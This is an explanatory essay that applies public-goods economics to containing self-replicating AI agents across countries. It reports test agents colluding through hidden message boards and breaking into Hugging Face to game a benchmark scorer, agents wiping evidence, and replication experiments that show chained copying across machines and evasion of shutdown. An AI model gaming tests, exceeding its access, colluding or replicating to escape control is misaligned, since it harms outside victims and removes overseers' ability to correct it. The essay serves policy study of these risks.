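# Containing self-replicating AI agents as a weakest-link global public good

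## Self-replicating agents and the idea of a global public good

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that copies itself, or the model it runs on, to new computers and keeps running there without a person directing each step. Containment is the effort to stop escaped agents from spreading. Computer networks cross borders, so an agent that one country removes from its machines may keep running in another. Economists have a theory of global public goods, which are benefits that reach every country and depend on what many countries do. Some of these goods are limited by the weakest national effort, while others need only a single strong one. Little published work applies this theory to escaped agents, so anyone applying it must draw inferences from the theory, recent evidence on AI agents, and older cases such as disease eradication.

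### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a model, a very large file of numbers called weights, which a developer sets by training. The weights do nothing by themselves. A separate program passes text to the model, reads the output, carries out any commands it contains (such as running code or opening a web page), feeds back the result and repeats. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport stresses that this arrangement is mundane, and that the "AI" in stories about AI going rogue is a model joined to a fairly simple program. The program can run on a laptop, but the most capable models need clusters of specialised chips.

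An agent can therefore copy itself in two ways. It might copy only its program to a new machine and keep sending requests to a model on the developer's servers, in which case the developer can stop the copy by refusing its requests. Or it might also copy the weights onto hardware able to run them, in which case the developer cannot shut the copy down. If the developer has published the weights, nobody needs to steal them to make this second kind of copy.

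Ordinary malware is much smaller than an AI agent. A computer worm is a small, fixed program that spreads by the few routes its author wrote into it, and defenders can stop it by closing those routes. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. An agent that carries such a model moves slowly and can run only on powerful machines, though smaller models need far less storage and computing power. But an agent is more flexible than a worm. *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a blog essay and therefore limited evidence, describes agents that could adapt to unfamiliar systems and learn from failed attempts, and adds that fully independent replication remains unproven. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) criticized writers on the subject for rarely examining the economics of replication or the limits that had held back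 earlier self-spreading programs. Hardware and its cost still limit replication, but lack of skill at breaking into computers has been much less of a limit since the summer of 2026.

### Breaking out, breaking in and escaping

News reports now use "rogue AI" for different kinds of events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four. An AI system breaks in when it gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, and it breaks out when it gets out of the environment meant to confine it. Both have happened. Full escape and insider infiltration are still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. Sourbut worries that people who confuse these types will misunderstand one another, overreacting to some dangers and underreacting to others.

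Here, an agent has fully escaped when it runs on computers that its developer neither supplies nor controls. For containment, it also matters whether the agent can keep replicating. An agent might escape only once, onto a single rented server, and run until the money runs out or the owner notices. Sustained replication is harder, because the copies must make new copies at least as fast as people find and delete the old ones. Researchers have got models to copy themselves in controlled experiments, but there is no known case of a population of agents keeping itself going in the wild.

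By contrast, cases of breaking out and breaking in accumulated during 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems before release, found that some agents under test had acted against real people and organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that agents running Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. The same article quotes a critic of the phrase "going rogue", who said that the agents in a separate case involving Anthropic had simply done what people told them to do. This is a fair caution about motive, but it matters less for containment, because a copy that spreads on instruction is as hard to remove as any other.

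### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case dates from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly an internal research model, on a benchmark named ExploitGym. Each task required an agent to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and bring back a string of characters (the flag) as proof. The test environment was supposed to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. Many tasks were probably beyond any agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

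On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages where other agents would come across them. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from the safety research group Redwood Research investigated what followed. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. According to a Fortune (2026) article of 29 July, the attack took some 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

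The agents did all this to cheat on a test. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the effort was wasted. Many agents already had the flag but continued because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

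Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It contained the intrusion and went public on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials, tightened its defences, hired forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, after agents had turned back towards its internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced it the next day.

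In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know what the board was or why it mattered. Their staff unintentionally wiped the board when they rebuilt the affected service after an outage, and the agents had a new one by 8 July.

The attack wound down because many of the agents' runs terminated on 12 July. METR does not know why so many stopped at once. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI began halting the remaining test runs, and it later quarantined the research model's weights. The agents had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, but their escape was not self-sustaining, because they still depended on runs that OpenAI had started and could stop. In its account, OpenAI does not describe any copy of the model running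 on outside machines, and Sourbut, who uses the incident as a running example, still classes full escape as hypothetical.

The evidence warrants some caution. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own network. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to review and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR states that the company removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes.

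OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If that is right, a later incident could begin with a model whose weights anyone can download, running on machines that no single company can turn off.

### Containment, elimination and suppression

Containment involves preventing release, detecting copies, shutting them down, and closing off the machines they could use. In July 2026, prevention failed and the victim detected the agents late. Shutting them down was easy because OpenAI was running them. If agents truly escaped, shutting them down would fall to the owners of the machines running them and to the governments with authority over those owners.

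Detection may be the job that changes most after an escape. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has lagged behind, and that they cannot contain what they cannot detect. The July record only partly supports this argument. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not switched it on for the tests. By OpenAI's own later estimate, the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, such monitoring works where the developer can read the agent's reasoning, which means on the developer's own machines. It offers little help with a copy on someone else's server abroad.

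The goal of containment can be either elimination or suppression. Elimination means reducing the number of running escaped copies to zero everywhere. Suppression means keeping the number low in a given country, without reaching zero worldwide. Suppose that a thousand copies are running in each of 100 countries and that 99 governments delete every copy on their territory. Although 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are gone, elimination has failed, and it would have failed even if the last country had held only one copy. Suppression has succeeded in the 99 countries for as long as they can keep removing copies that arrive from the hundredth.

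Governments suppress ordinary cybercrime without expecting to eliminate it. Sourbut estimates that it costs trillions of dollars a year but still judges it largely manageable, because much of cyberdefence consists of finding weaknesses as soon as attackers do and patching them. Whether countries could similarly tolerate a small population of escaped agents depends on how quickly deleted copies would return and how much harm a few could do. Nobody has had occasion to measure either. Even if every running copy were deleted, someone could start the agent again from weights saved on a disk.

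### Is containment a public good?

A public good is non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from enjoying it, and non-rival, meaning that one party's enjoyment leaves just as much for everyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) classifies some international examples this way. A cross-border oil reserve is both excludable and rival, so it is a private good. A satellite network is non-rival, but its operator can exclude those who do not pay, which makes it a club good. Fish in the open ocean are rival, because every fish that one fleet catches is lost to the rest, but no one can easily fence them off. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are both non-excludable and non-rival, and because their benefits reach all countries, they are global public goods.

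In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues wrote about AI safety in general, so applying the tests to escaped agents is a further inference. Elimination passes easily, because if no copies are running anywhere, no country can be denied the resulting safety, and one country's safety takes nothing from another's. Suppression passes only in part. A government that clears the machines in its territory gives all its residents a shared benefit, but foreigners gain only to the extent that fewer attacks reach them from there. The means of containment can fail the tests, because a team of specialists working in one capital is not available in another, and a state that knows where copies are running can keep that information to itself. Blomquist and colleagues make the same distinction for AI safety generally, arguing that safety may be a public good even where the tools and expertise that produce it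 are scarce or easy to withhold.

The classification matters because people tend to undersupply public goods. Whoever pays for one bears the whole cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit, and others benefit without paying. Blomquist and colleagues expect AI companies to underinvest in safety for this reason, and governments to do the same when they can rely on the efforts of others. The July incident fits this pattern, although it does not prove that cost was the motive. OpenAI had safeguards for its public products that it did not apply to the internal tests. It later found that the program and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Hugging Face suffered much of the damage that resulted from the missing safeguards.

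The paper is exploratory and recommends no specific policy. Its sixteen authors come from institutions that include the Carnegie Endowment, Oxford, Tsinghua and the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, and they have several reservations about the framing they examine. One is that it may dilute accountability. A few companies and states build the most advanced systems, and calling safety everyone's task may understate their responsibility. This concern seems right about preventing release, where OpenAI's responsibility in July was plain, but less so about removing copies that have already spread, which only local authorities may be able to do.

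Another reservation is the "safety-capability paradox". Some safety work requires advanced AI or helps to advance it, so states may refuse to share that work with rivals. Containment faces this difficulty in practice. OpenAI now uses its own models to probe its defences for weaknesses, and an attacker can use such a tool for the same purpose.

The paper also raises objections based on equity and sovereignty. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as a brake on their development, imposed to address risks that arise mostly elsewhere, and states in general resist supranational control. Both objections apply with some force to containment, which would require governments with no advanced AI industry to police their data centres for other countries' escaped models.

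Global public goods differ in how much they depend on each state. Blomquist and colleagues note that some need the sum of everyone's efforts, some are only as secure as their weakest point, and some need one breakthrough. They also use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, a set of actors with enough resources, and enough to gain, that they will supply a public good whatever the rest do. A few rich states might well form such a group and pay for detection tools, but they could not in the same way delete copies from machines in a country that refuses to cooperate. It is unclear how much the efforts of other countries would achieve if one country let agents run.

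## Three ways national efforts combine, and the containment tasks each one fits

How much one idle country harms a shared effort depends on how countries' contributions combine. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that contributions to many public goods do not simply add up, as economists had long assumed. He called the rule that turns individual contributions into a shared result the "social composition function". Sandler (2006) later applied the idea to military alliances, counterterrorism and the spread of weapons, and showed that different rules can have very different implications for policy.

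### Hirshleifer's island

Hirshleifer's example was Anarchia, an imaginary island prone to flooding. The blog post *flooding and weak link game* (2012) tells the story with four inhabitants, who each own part of the coast and decide how high a dike to build there. The island is only as safe as its lowest dike, because seawater that gets in at that point floods everyone's land.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall to illustrate the three ways efforts can combine. If safety depends on the wall's overall strength, every builder's work adds to it. If safety depends on the wall's lowest point, only the builder of that section can improve it. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, work on the others is redundant.

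Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the contributions of n countries, and let X be the level of the public good that all of them enjoy. The three rules are:

- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the smallest contribution
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), the largest contribution

Suppose countries A, B and C put in efforts of 8, 6 and 1. The level of the good and the gain from one more unit of effort by each country are as follows.

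| Rule | Level of the good | One more unit from A | One more unit from B | One more unit from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 15 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Best shot | 8 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Under weakest link, anything A and B each do beyond their first unit adds nothing to the level. Only C can raise it, and only up to 6, where B's effort becomes the limit. Under best shot, C would have to go from 1 to more than 8 to raise the level. If C stopped contributing, the level would fall from 15 to 14 under summation and from 1 to 0 under weakest link, but stay at 8 under best shot.

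Hirshleifer corrected one of his diagrams two years later, in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985). The diagram showed two people's indifference curves, which are lines joining the combinations of contributions that one person likes equally well. An islander with the lower dike gains nothing when the neighbour builds higher, so in that region the islander's curve must be a straight line. The original drawing got this wrong, though Hirshleifer noted that it would have been closer to correct for goods between summation and weakest link, where extra height from the neighbour still helps a little.

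### Between the extremes

Hirshleifer's formula for goods of this intermediate kind ranks the contributions from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. It reduces to ordinary summation when every weight is 1, and to weakest link when the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and all the others have 0. Weights that fall from the smallest contribution to the largest produce something in between. With invented weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the efforts of C, B and A in the example come to 1 + 3 + 0.8 = 4.8. One more unit of effort from C adds 1 to this total, while one from B adds 0.5 and one from A adds 0.1.

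In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) write that the pure forms are uncommon among the problems countries face together. They suggest that two milder forms may fit better. In a weaker-link good, the smallest contribution has the largest effect at the margin, but larger contributions also help. In a better-shot good, the largest contribution has the largest effect, but smaller ones also help. They give the Salk and Sabin polio vaccines as an example of a better-shot good, because even the second-best vaccine brought benefits.

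In their numerical examples, two countries supply a total of two units of effort. In the weaker-link example, each country's benefit is 4 if each supplies one unit, but only 3 if one country supplies both units. In the better-shot example, the benefit is 6 if each supplies one unit and 7 if one country supplies both.

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, cover the whole range with one formula, building on earlier work by Cornes:

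X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Economists call this a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". The positive weights β allow some countries to matter more than others. The number ρ (rho, which can't be zero) determines how well one country's effort can substitute for another's. With equal weights, ρ = 1 is the summation case. Values below 1 give weaker-link goods, approaching weakest link as ρ falls towards minus infinity, while values above 1 give better-shot goods, approaching best shot as ρ grows without limit.

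If A, B and C each have a weight of one third, equal efforts of 5 produce a level of 5, whatever the value of ρ. (With weights of 1 and a negative ρ, three equal efforts would produce less than any one of them, which makes comparison awkward.) Summation then appears as an average. Efforts of 8, 6 and 1 give these results:

| Value of ρ | Level of the good | One more unit from A | One more unit from B | One more unit from C |
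|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (weaker-link) | 2.32 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +1.47 |
| 1 (summation, as an average) | 5.00 | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| 2 (better-shot) | 5.80 | +0.47 | +0.36 | +0.09 |

At ρ = −1, A can still improve the outcome, but it would need many units of effort to achieve what C could with one.

The choice of formula matters a good deal when a country does nothing. If C's effort falls to zero, Hirshleifer's weighted sum drops from 4.8 to 3.8, so most of the good survives. In the CES formula with ρ = −1, the level drops to zero, as it would under weakest link. With ρ = 0.5, which is also a weaker-link case, it drops only from about 4.4 to 3.1. Arce and Sandler define weaker-link goods so that one country can achieve something even if the other contributes nothing, which rules out the CES formula with a negative ρ. Calling a task "weaker-link" therefore does not settle whether one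 country can ruin it by refusing to take part.

### Varian's model of a reliable system

Varian applied the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. In his model a system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of everyone's efforts. Participant i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ, so i's expected payoff is P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ. If all participants consider only their own payoffs, the one with the highest benefit-cost ratio, vᵢ/cᵢ, determines reliability under summation and best shot, while the one with the lowest ratio determines it under weakest link.

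Adding participants can therefore raise reliability under summation but lower it under weakest link. Suppose that everyone values success at 1, and that P = 1 − e^(−F), a convenient form in which each unit of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk. Three participants with costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 then achieve a reliability of 90% under summation, but 50% at best under weakest link. If a fourth participant with a cost of 0.8 joins, reliability stays at 90% under summation, but the best achievable under weakest link falls to 20%. A newcomer with a cost below 0.1 would improve the summation result but not the weakest-link one. Varian also shows that adding identical participants does not reduce reliability even under weakest link. Reliability falls because participants differ, and states differ enormously in what computer security costs them and how much they care about it.

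The rule also affects whom the law should hold responsible for a failure. Where efforts add up, Varian would fine whoever could have reduced the risk most cheaply. Where the weakest effort determines the outcome, making one party pay is generally not enough, so a court has to set a standard of due care for every participant and hold liable those who fall below it.

### Sorting the tasks of containment

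The following table classifies each containment task separately. The classification is an inference from these economists' rules, because none of them was writing about escaped AI agents. The table splits detection into recognising an agent and tracing all its copies, because the two have different requirements.

| Task | Closest rule | Whose extra effort counts most |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a first release | Weaker-link, among states with dangerous models | The state with the least careful developer |
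| Finding a vulnerability and writing a patch | Best-shot | The most capable team, if it shares the result |
| Installing patches | Weaker-link | States with many unpatched machines |
| Recognising an escaped agent | Better-shot | The best-placed observers |
| Tracing its copies | Weaker-link | States that keep or share few records |
| Denying agents income | Between summation and weaker-link | Large financial centres, or lax ones if money moves easily |
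| Shutting down machines, for suppression | Weaker-link | States where many copies run |
| Shutting down machines, for elimination | Close to weakest-link | The last state with a running copy |

#### Preventing a first release

Preventing escapes is a weaker-link task rather than a strictly weakest-link one, because one careless developer is enough to release an agent but care by the others still reduces the danger. Suppose five developers have models capable of escaping, with independent yearly escape chances of 1% at four of them and 20% at the fifth. The chance of at least one escape is then about 23%. If the four careful developers eliminated their risk entirely, it would fall to 20%. If the careless one merely halved its risk, it would fall below 14%. Most of the possible improvement is therefore at the fifth developer.

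*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competition between AI companies with a similar structure. Two firms choose how fast to advance. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that depends on how far past the threshold that firm is. If the threshold is 10 and the firms are at 12 and 7, the gap is 2, and the firm at 7 cannot reduce it by pausing. Because the risk depends on the largest capability, as in a best-shot problem, safety depends on the firm that has held back least, which makes restraint a weakest-link problem.

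The parallel with escapes is incomplete. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms, although they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The disaster in their model could be of any kind, and its risk depends only on capability. In the July 2026 incident, the risk also depended on safeguards, which OpenAI had left off. A less advanced developer with poor safeguards could be more likely than the leader to cause an escape.

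#### Finding flaws and closing them

Agents that break into computers rely on flaws in software. Once one team finds a flaw and writes a patch, everyone can use the patch at almost no extra cost, and a second team that finds the same flaw adds little. One very capable searcher can find many of these flaws. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in networks believed to be highly secure. Different teams also find different flaws, so this task is partly of the better-shot type.

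However, best-shot work benefits every country only if whoever does it shares the result, and a state that plans to use a flaw against its rivals has a reason not to help them fix it. The same article describes a US government order for Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent models, and reports that company engineers were helping the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, with offensive operations.

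Someone writes a patch once, but owners must install it on every affected machine. Arce and Sandler class protection against computer viruses as a weaker-link good because it depends on precautions by all the users of a network. Their classification carries over well to agents. Suppose that countries A, B and C each have a million unpatched machines, and that each unit of effort patches half of those remaining, because the easy ones come first and the neglected ones take longer to find. With efforts of 8, 6 and 1, A has about 3,900 unpatched machines left, B about 15,600 and C 500,000. One more unit of effort would patch about 2,000 machines in A, 7,800 in B and 250,000 in C. A and B can still contribute, but C has 96% of the machines that remain unpatched.

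A published patch can make things worse for a country that is slow to install it. The patch gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs, and an agent could study it and then search for machines that are still unpatched.

#### Recognising and tracing agents

Recognising that an agent has escaped depends mostly on the best observer. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, describe intelligence agencies hunting terrorists as a best-shot case, because only one agency needs to uncover a plot. Similarly, a single laboratory or security firm could identify an escaped agent and tell the rest of the world what to look for. Arce and Sandler class atmospheric monitoring and treaty verification as better-shot, meaning that efforts below the largest still add something. This category fits the detection of escaped agents better than best-shot does, since several observers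 see different parts of the internet.

Finding all the copies is harder from one place. In July, Hugging Face could see the intrusion into its systems but not where it came from. An escaped agent would scatter the information needed to trace it much more widely. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) demonstrates chain replication across geographically distant locations. If such a chain ran from country A through C to B, and C kept no records, investigators in B would have trouble tracing it back to A. They might still find the copies in A by other means, so one uncooperative country makes tracing harder but not impossible.

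#### Denying agents income

An agent that rents servers needs money, and might get it from online work, fraud or theft. Every bank, exchange or marketplace that refuses to deal with such agents reduces their opportunities, and large financial centres can reduce them the most, so national efforts are partly additive. But agents would presumably move to the services with the weakest checks, and the more easily money moves, the more the laxest countries matter. Arce and Sandler class enforcing treaties against smuggling as a weaker-link good, and blocking payments raises much the same difficulty.

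Even so, a few lax countries need not defeat the whole effort. In an extension of Varian's model with an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if its ratio of cost to potential gain is higher than the defender's. By analogy, governments would not have to close every source of income if the remaining ones paid too little to cover server costs. This reasoning does not apply to an agent that runs on machines it has broken into, because it does not pay for servers.

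### Shutting down copies

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, considers agents that can copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. It warns that once a population of them is in the wild, no party can enforce a shutdown across all the systems involved. Governments would be in a similar position because none has authority over machines abroad, though a strong state might use pressure or force.

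If the goal is elimination, we can score each country 1 when no copies are running there and 0 otherwise. The world has eliminated the agent only if the lowest score is 1, which is the weakest-link rule. This version is stricter than the one with dikes. Raising the lowest dike a little makes everyone on Anarchia a little safer, but a country that cuts its copies from 1,000 to 10 still scores 0. If clearing a country takes an effort of 5, and A, B and C make efforts of 8, 6 and 1, then A and B are clear, and C could double its effort without changing the outcome. Every country must also be clear at the same time, or copies will return to countries that had removed them.

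Arce and Sandler list the eradication of pests and crop diseases as a weaker-link good because effort beyond the lowest still adds to people's well-being, though by less and less. That is true of reducing the number of pests or running copies, but not of reaching zero. The weaker-link label therefore fits the suppression of agents, which benefits the countries that do it even if elimination fails.

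In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks objects that an islander on Hirshleifer's Anarchia could build a dike around all of his own land, including the boundary with his neighbour. Brooks imagines a square island divided into two equal halves. The coast of each half is as long as two sides of the square, and an inner wall adds a third. An owner who builds all three stays dry no matter what the neighbour does. The neighbour can shelter behind the inner wall and build only his two sides of coast. This is wasteful, because together they build five sides when four would protect the whole island, but protection on Anarchia does not have to equal the lowest contribution.

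Brooks finds the same weakness in other textbook examples. A wartime convoy is supposed to be only as safe as its slowest ship, but convoys left behind ships with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* was fast enough to cross most of the Atlantic alone. Brooks accepts that a good can be defined so that everyone gets only the level set by the lowest contribution, but doubts that many practical cases fit that definition.

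A country that patches its machines and deletes copies as they arrive is building something like an inner wall. It can suppress agents at home even if its neighbour does nothing, although it will have to work harder than if the neighbour helped. Elimination is one of the few goods to which Brooks's objection does not apply. A country cannot achieve it by protecting only itself, because a copy running next door prevents elimination just as much as a copy at home.

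### Two hard cases

One might want to rank countries once and for all, with rich and technically advanced states at the top and poor ones at the bottom. This would be a mistake, because the most capable state may also have the laboratories from which agents are likeliest to escape. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face was, by OpenAI's account, the work of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Anthropic reproduced some of its own models' security incidents in simulation and tested two other models there. They took harmful actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that the company found concerning. (They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is careful about applying the result to the real world.)

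Both companies are American. The United States is probably among the countries best able to find software flaws and recognise escaped agents, but it may also be where an escape is most likely to begin. It could therefore be country A for writing patches and country C for preventing a release. Its patches would help after an escape but would not undo it.

This case also raises the question of how to measure a country's contribution. On Hirshleifer's island, protection depends on the height of each owner's dike, and an owner with a long coast needs more earth to reach a given height than an owner with a short one. Similarly, a state with several large AI laboratories may spend more on security than all other states combined and still fall short. For containment, x should stand for the share of the necessary work a state has done, regardless of what that work costs.

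A state with almost no computers has no laboratories from which an agent could escape, so it has nothing to do to prevent a first release. The weakest-link minimum should include only states that have some of this work to do. Otherwise, this state would score zero, and the rule would give the false result that prevention had failed everywhere. The state also has little effect on patching. If it owned 1,000 vulnerable machines and patched none of them, it would still have fewer vulnerable machines than country A had after all its efforts.

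A single machine that can run the agent, though, is enough to prevent elimination. Many machines in such a country could not currently run the most capable models, but smaller models may change that. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, could complete the whole process in a simplified test. In October, Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

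Agents of this kind might spread slowly, doubling in number over days, but nobody could shut them off from a central point. A state with no data centres and a few thousand television boxes would then matter as much as any other to eliminating them, even if it hardly affected how well the rest of the world could suppress them.

No single rule therefore describes how national efforts combine across all containment tasks. Elimination comes closest to weakest link, because success at the other tasks can make it easier for the last country to remove its copies, but that country still has to remove them itself.

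## Whether one country is enough to shelter a population of agents

One uncooperative country can prevent elimination permanently only if agents there can keep replacing the copies they lose. A single running copy is enough to prevent elimination while it lasts, but machines break, owners reinstall their software, and hosting companies cut off customers who stop paying. If the copies in that country died out by themselves within a few months, the other countries would only have to keep their own machines clean and wait.

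The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, calls agents that could do this "sovereign agents". Its report *Sovereign Agents*, by Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, concerns agents that operate outside human control. Hermes (2026), in *Guilty On Two Counts*, a blog post in the voice of an AI, quotes the report as saying that such agents "pursue open-ended, evolving survival" and that "if sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon." Euronews' *'Sovereign AI agents' could evade every kill switch and threaten national security* (2026) describes the worry as agents that never stop, in contrast to agents that go rogue on a particular task. By this standard the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were rogue but not sovereign, as Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out, because they neither copied their weights nor looked for replacement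 computers.

### What agents have managed in tests

In 2024 METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test four abilities: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights, setting up copies on new computers, and persisting there for long periods. They found that the five leading models they tested did not yet pose a credible threat, but succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Because RepliBench scored the tasks separately, it could not show whether a model would complete all of them in a row.

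In May 2026 researchers at Palisade Research joined several of the steps together. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, they gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a particular server, copy a model and its accompanying program onto it, and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. These results leave out runs in which the model refused the task:

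| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open weights) | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 47 | 9 | 19% |
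| Qwen3.6-35B (open weights) | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their scores measure skill at the task, whereas the Qwen models did reproduce themselves. Because the number of runs is small, the true success rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%. But the rise from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, nine months later, is too large to be chance.

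Qwen3.6-27B also made a chain of copies across machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. From one prompt, it produced three working copies in succession in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last could have kept copying itself if the researchers had not stopped the experiment. Borders did not slow the agent down, but according to the Palisade team's comments in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, they would create a "jurisdictional nightmare" for anyone trying to shut it down.

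The target servers were much easier to break into than most real ones. Each had one simple weakness and none of the usual layers of defence, and the agent knew its target's address. Outside the test, an agent would have to find machines that were reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips. The researchers think finding them is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test this. Security experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos cannot feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs so much hardware.

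A refuge would remove some of these obstacles. Network traffic there might go unmonitored, and if the machines' owners tolerate the agents or run them on purpose, the agents do not have to break in. The Palisade paper cites an earlier experiment in which an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, had access to the target from the start and copied itself in 70% of attempts. That is about twice the success rate of the best open model in the harder test, and it may be the better guide to what would happen in a country where nobody objects.

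The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman ran a small model across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes in one of their October experiments at Anthropic. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a security company's blog post, lists a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters among the models in the study. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size needs 26 gigabytes of memory, which is more than an inexpensive box has, but splitting it across 15 boxes takes less than 2 gigabytes on each. The model runs more slowly this way because the boxes have to pass data to one another for every piece of text it produces.

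These experiments have limits too. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the simplified tests GLM-5.2 passed left out some security steps. Critics cited by The Dispute Index object that the controlling model ran elsewhere, so the experiments do not show self-replication. This objection has some merit, because if the controlling model runs in a data centre, the boxes still depend on one. The experiments are better evidence that cheap devices can run a model than that a model running on them could spread unaided.

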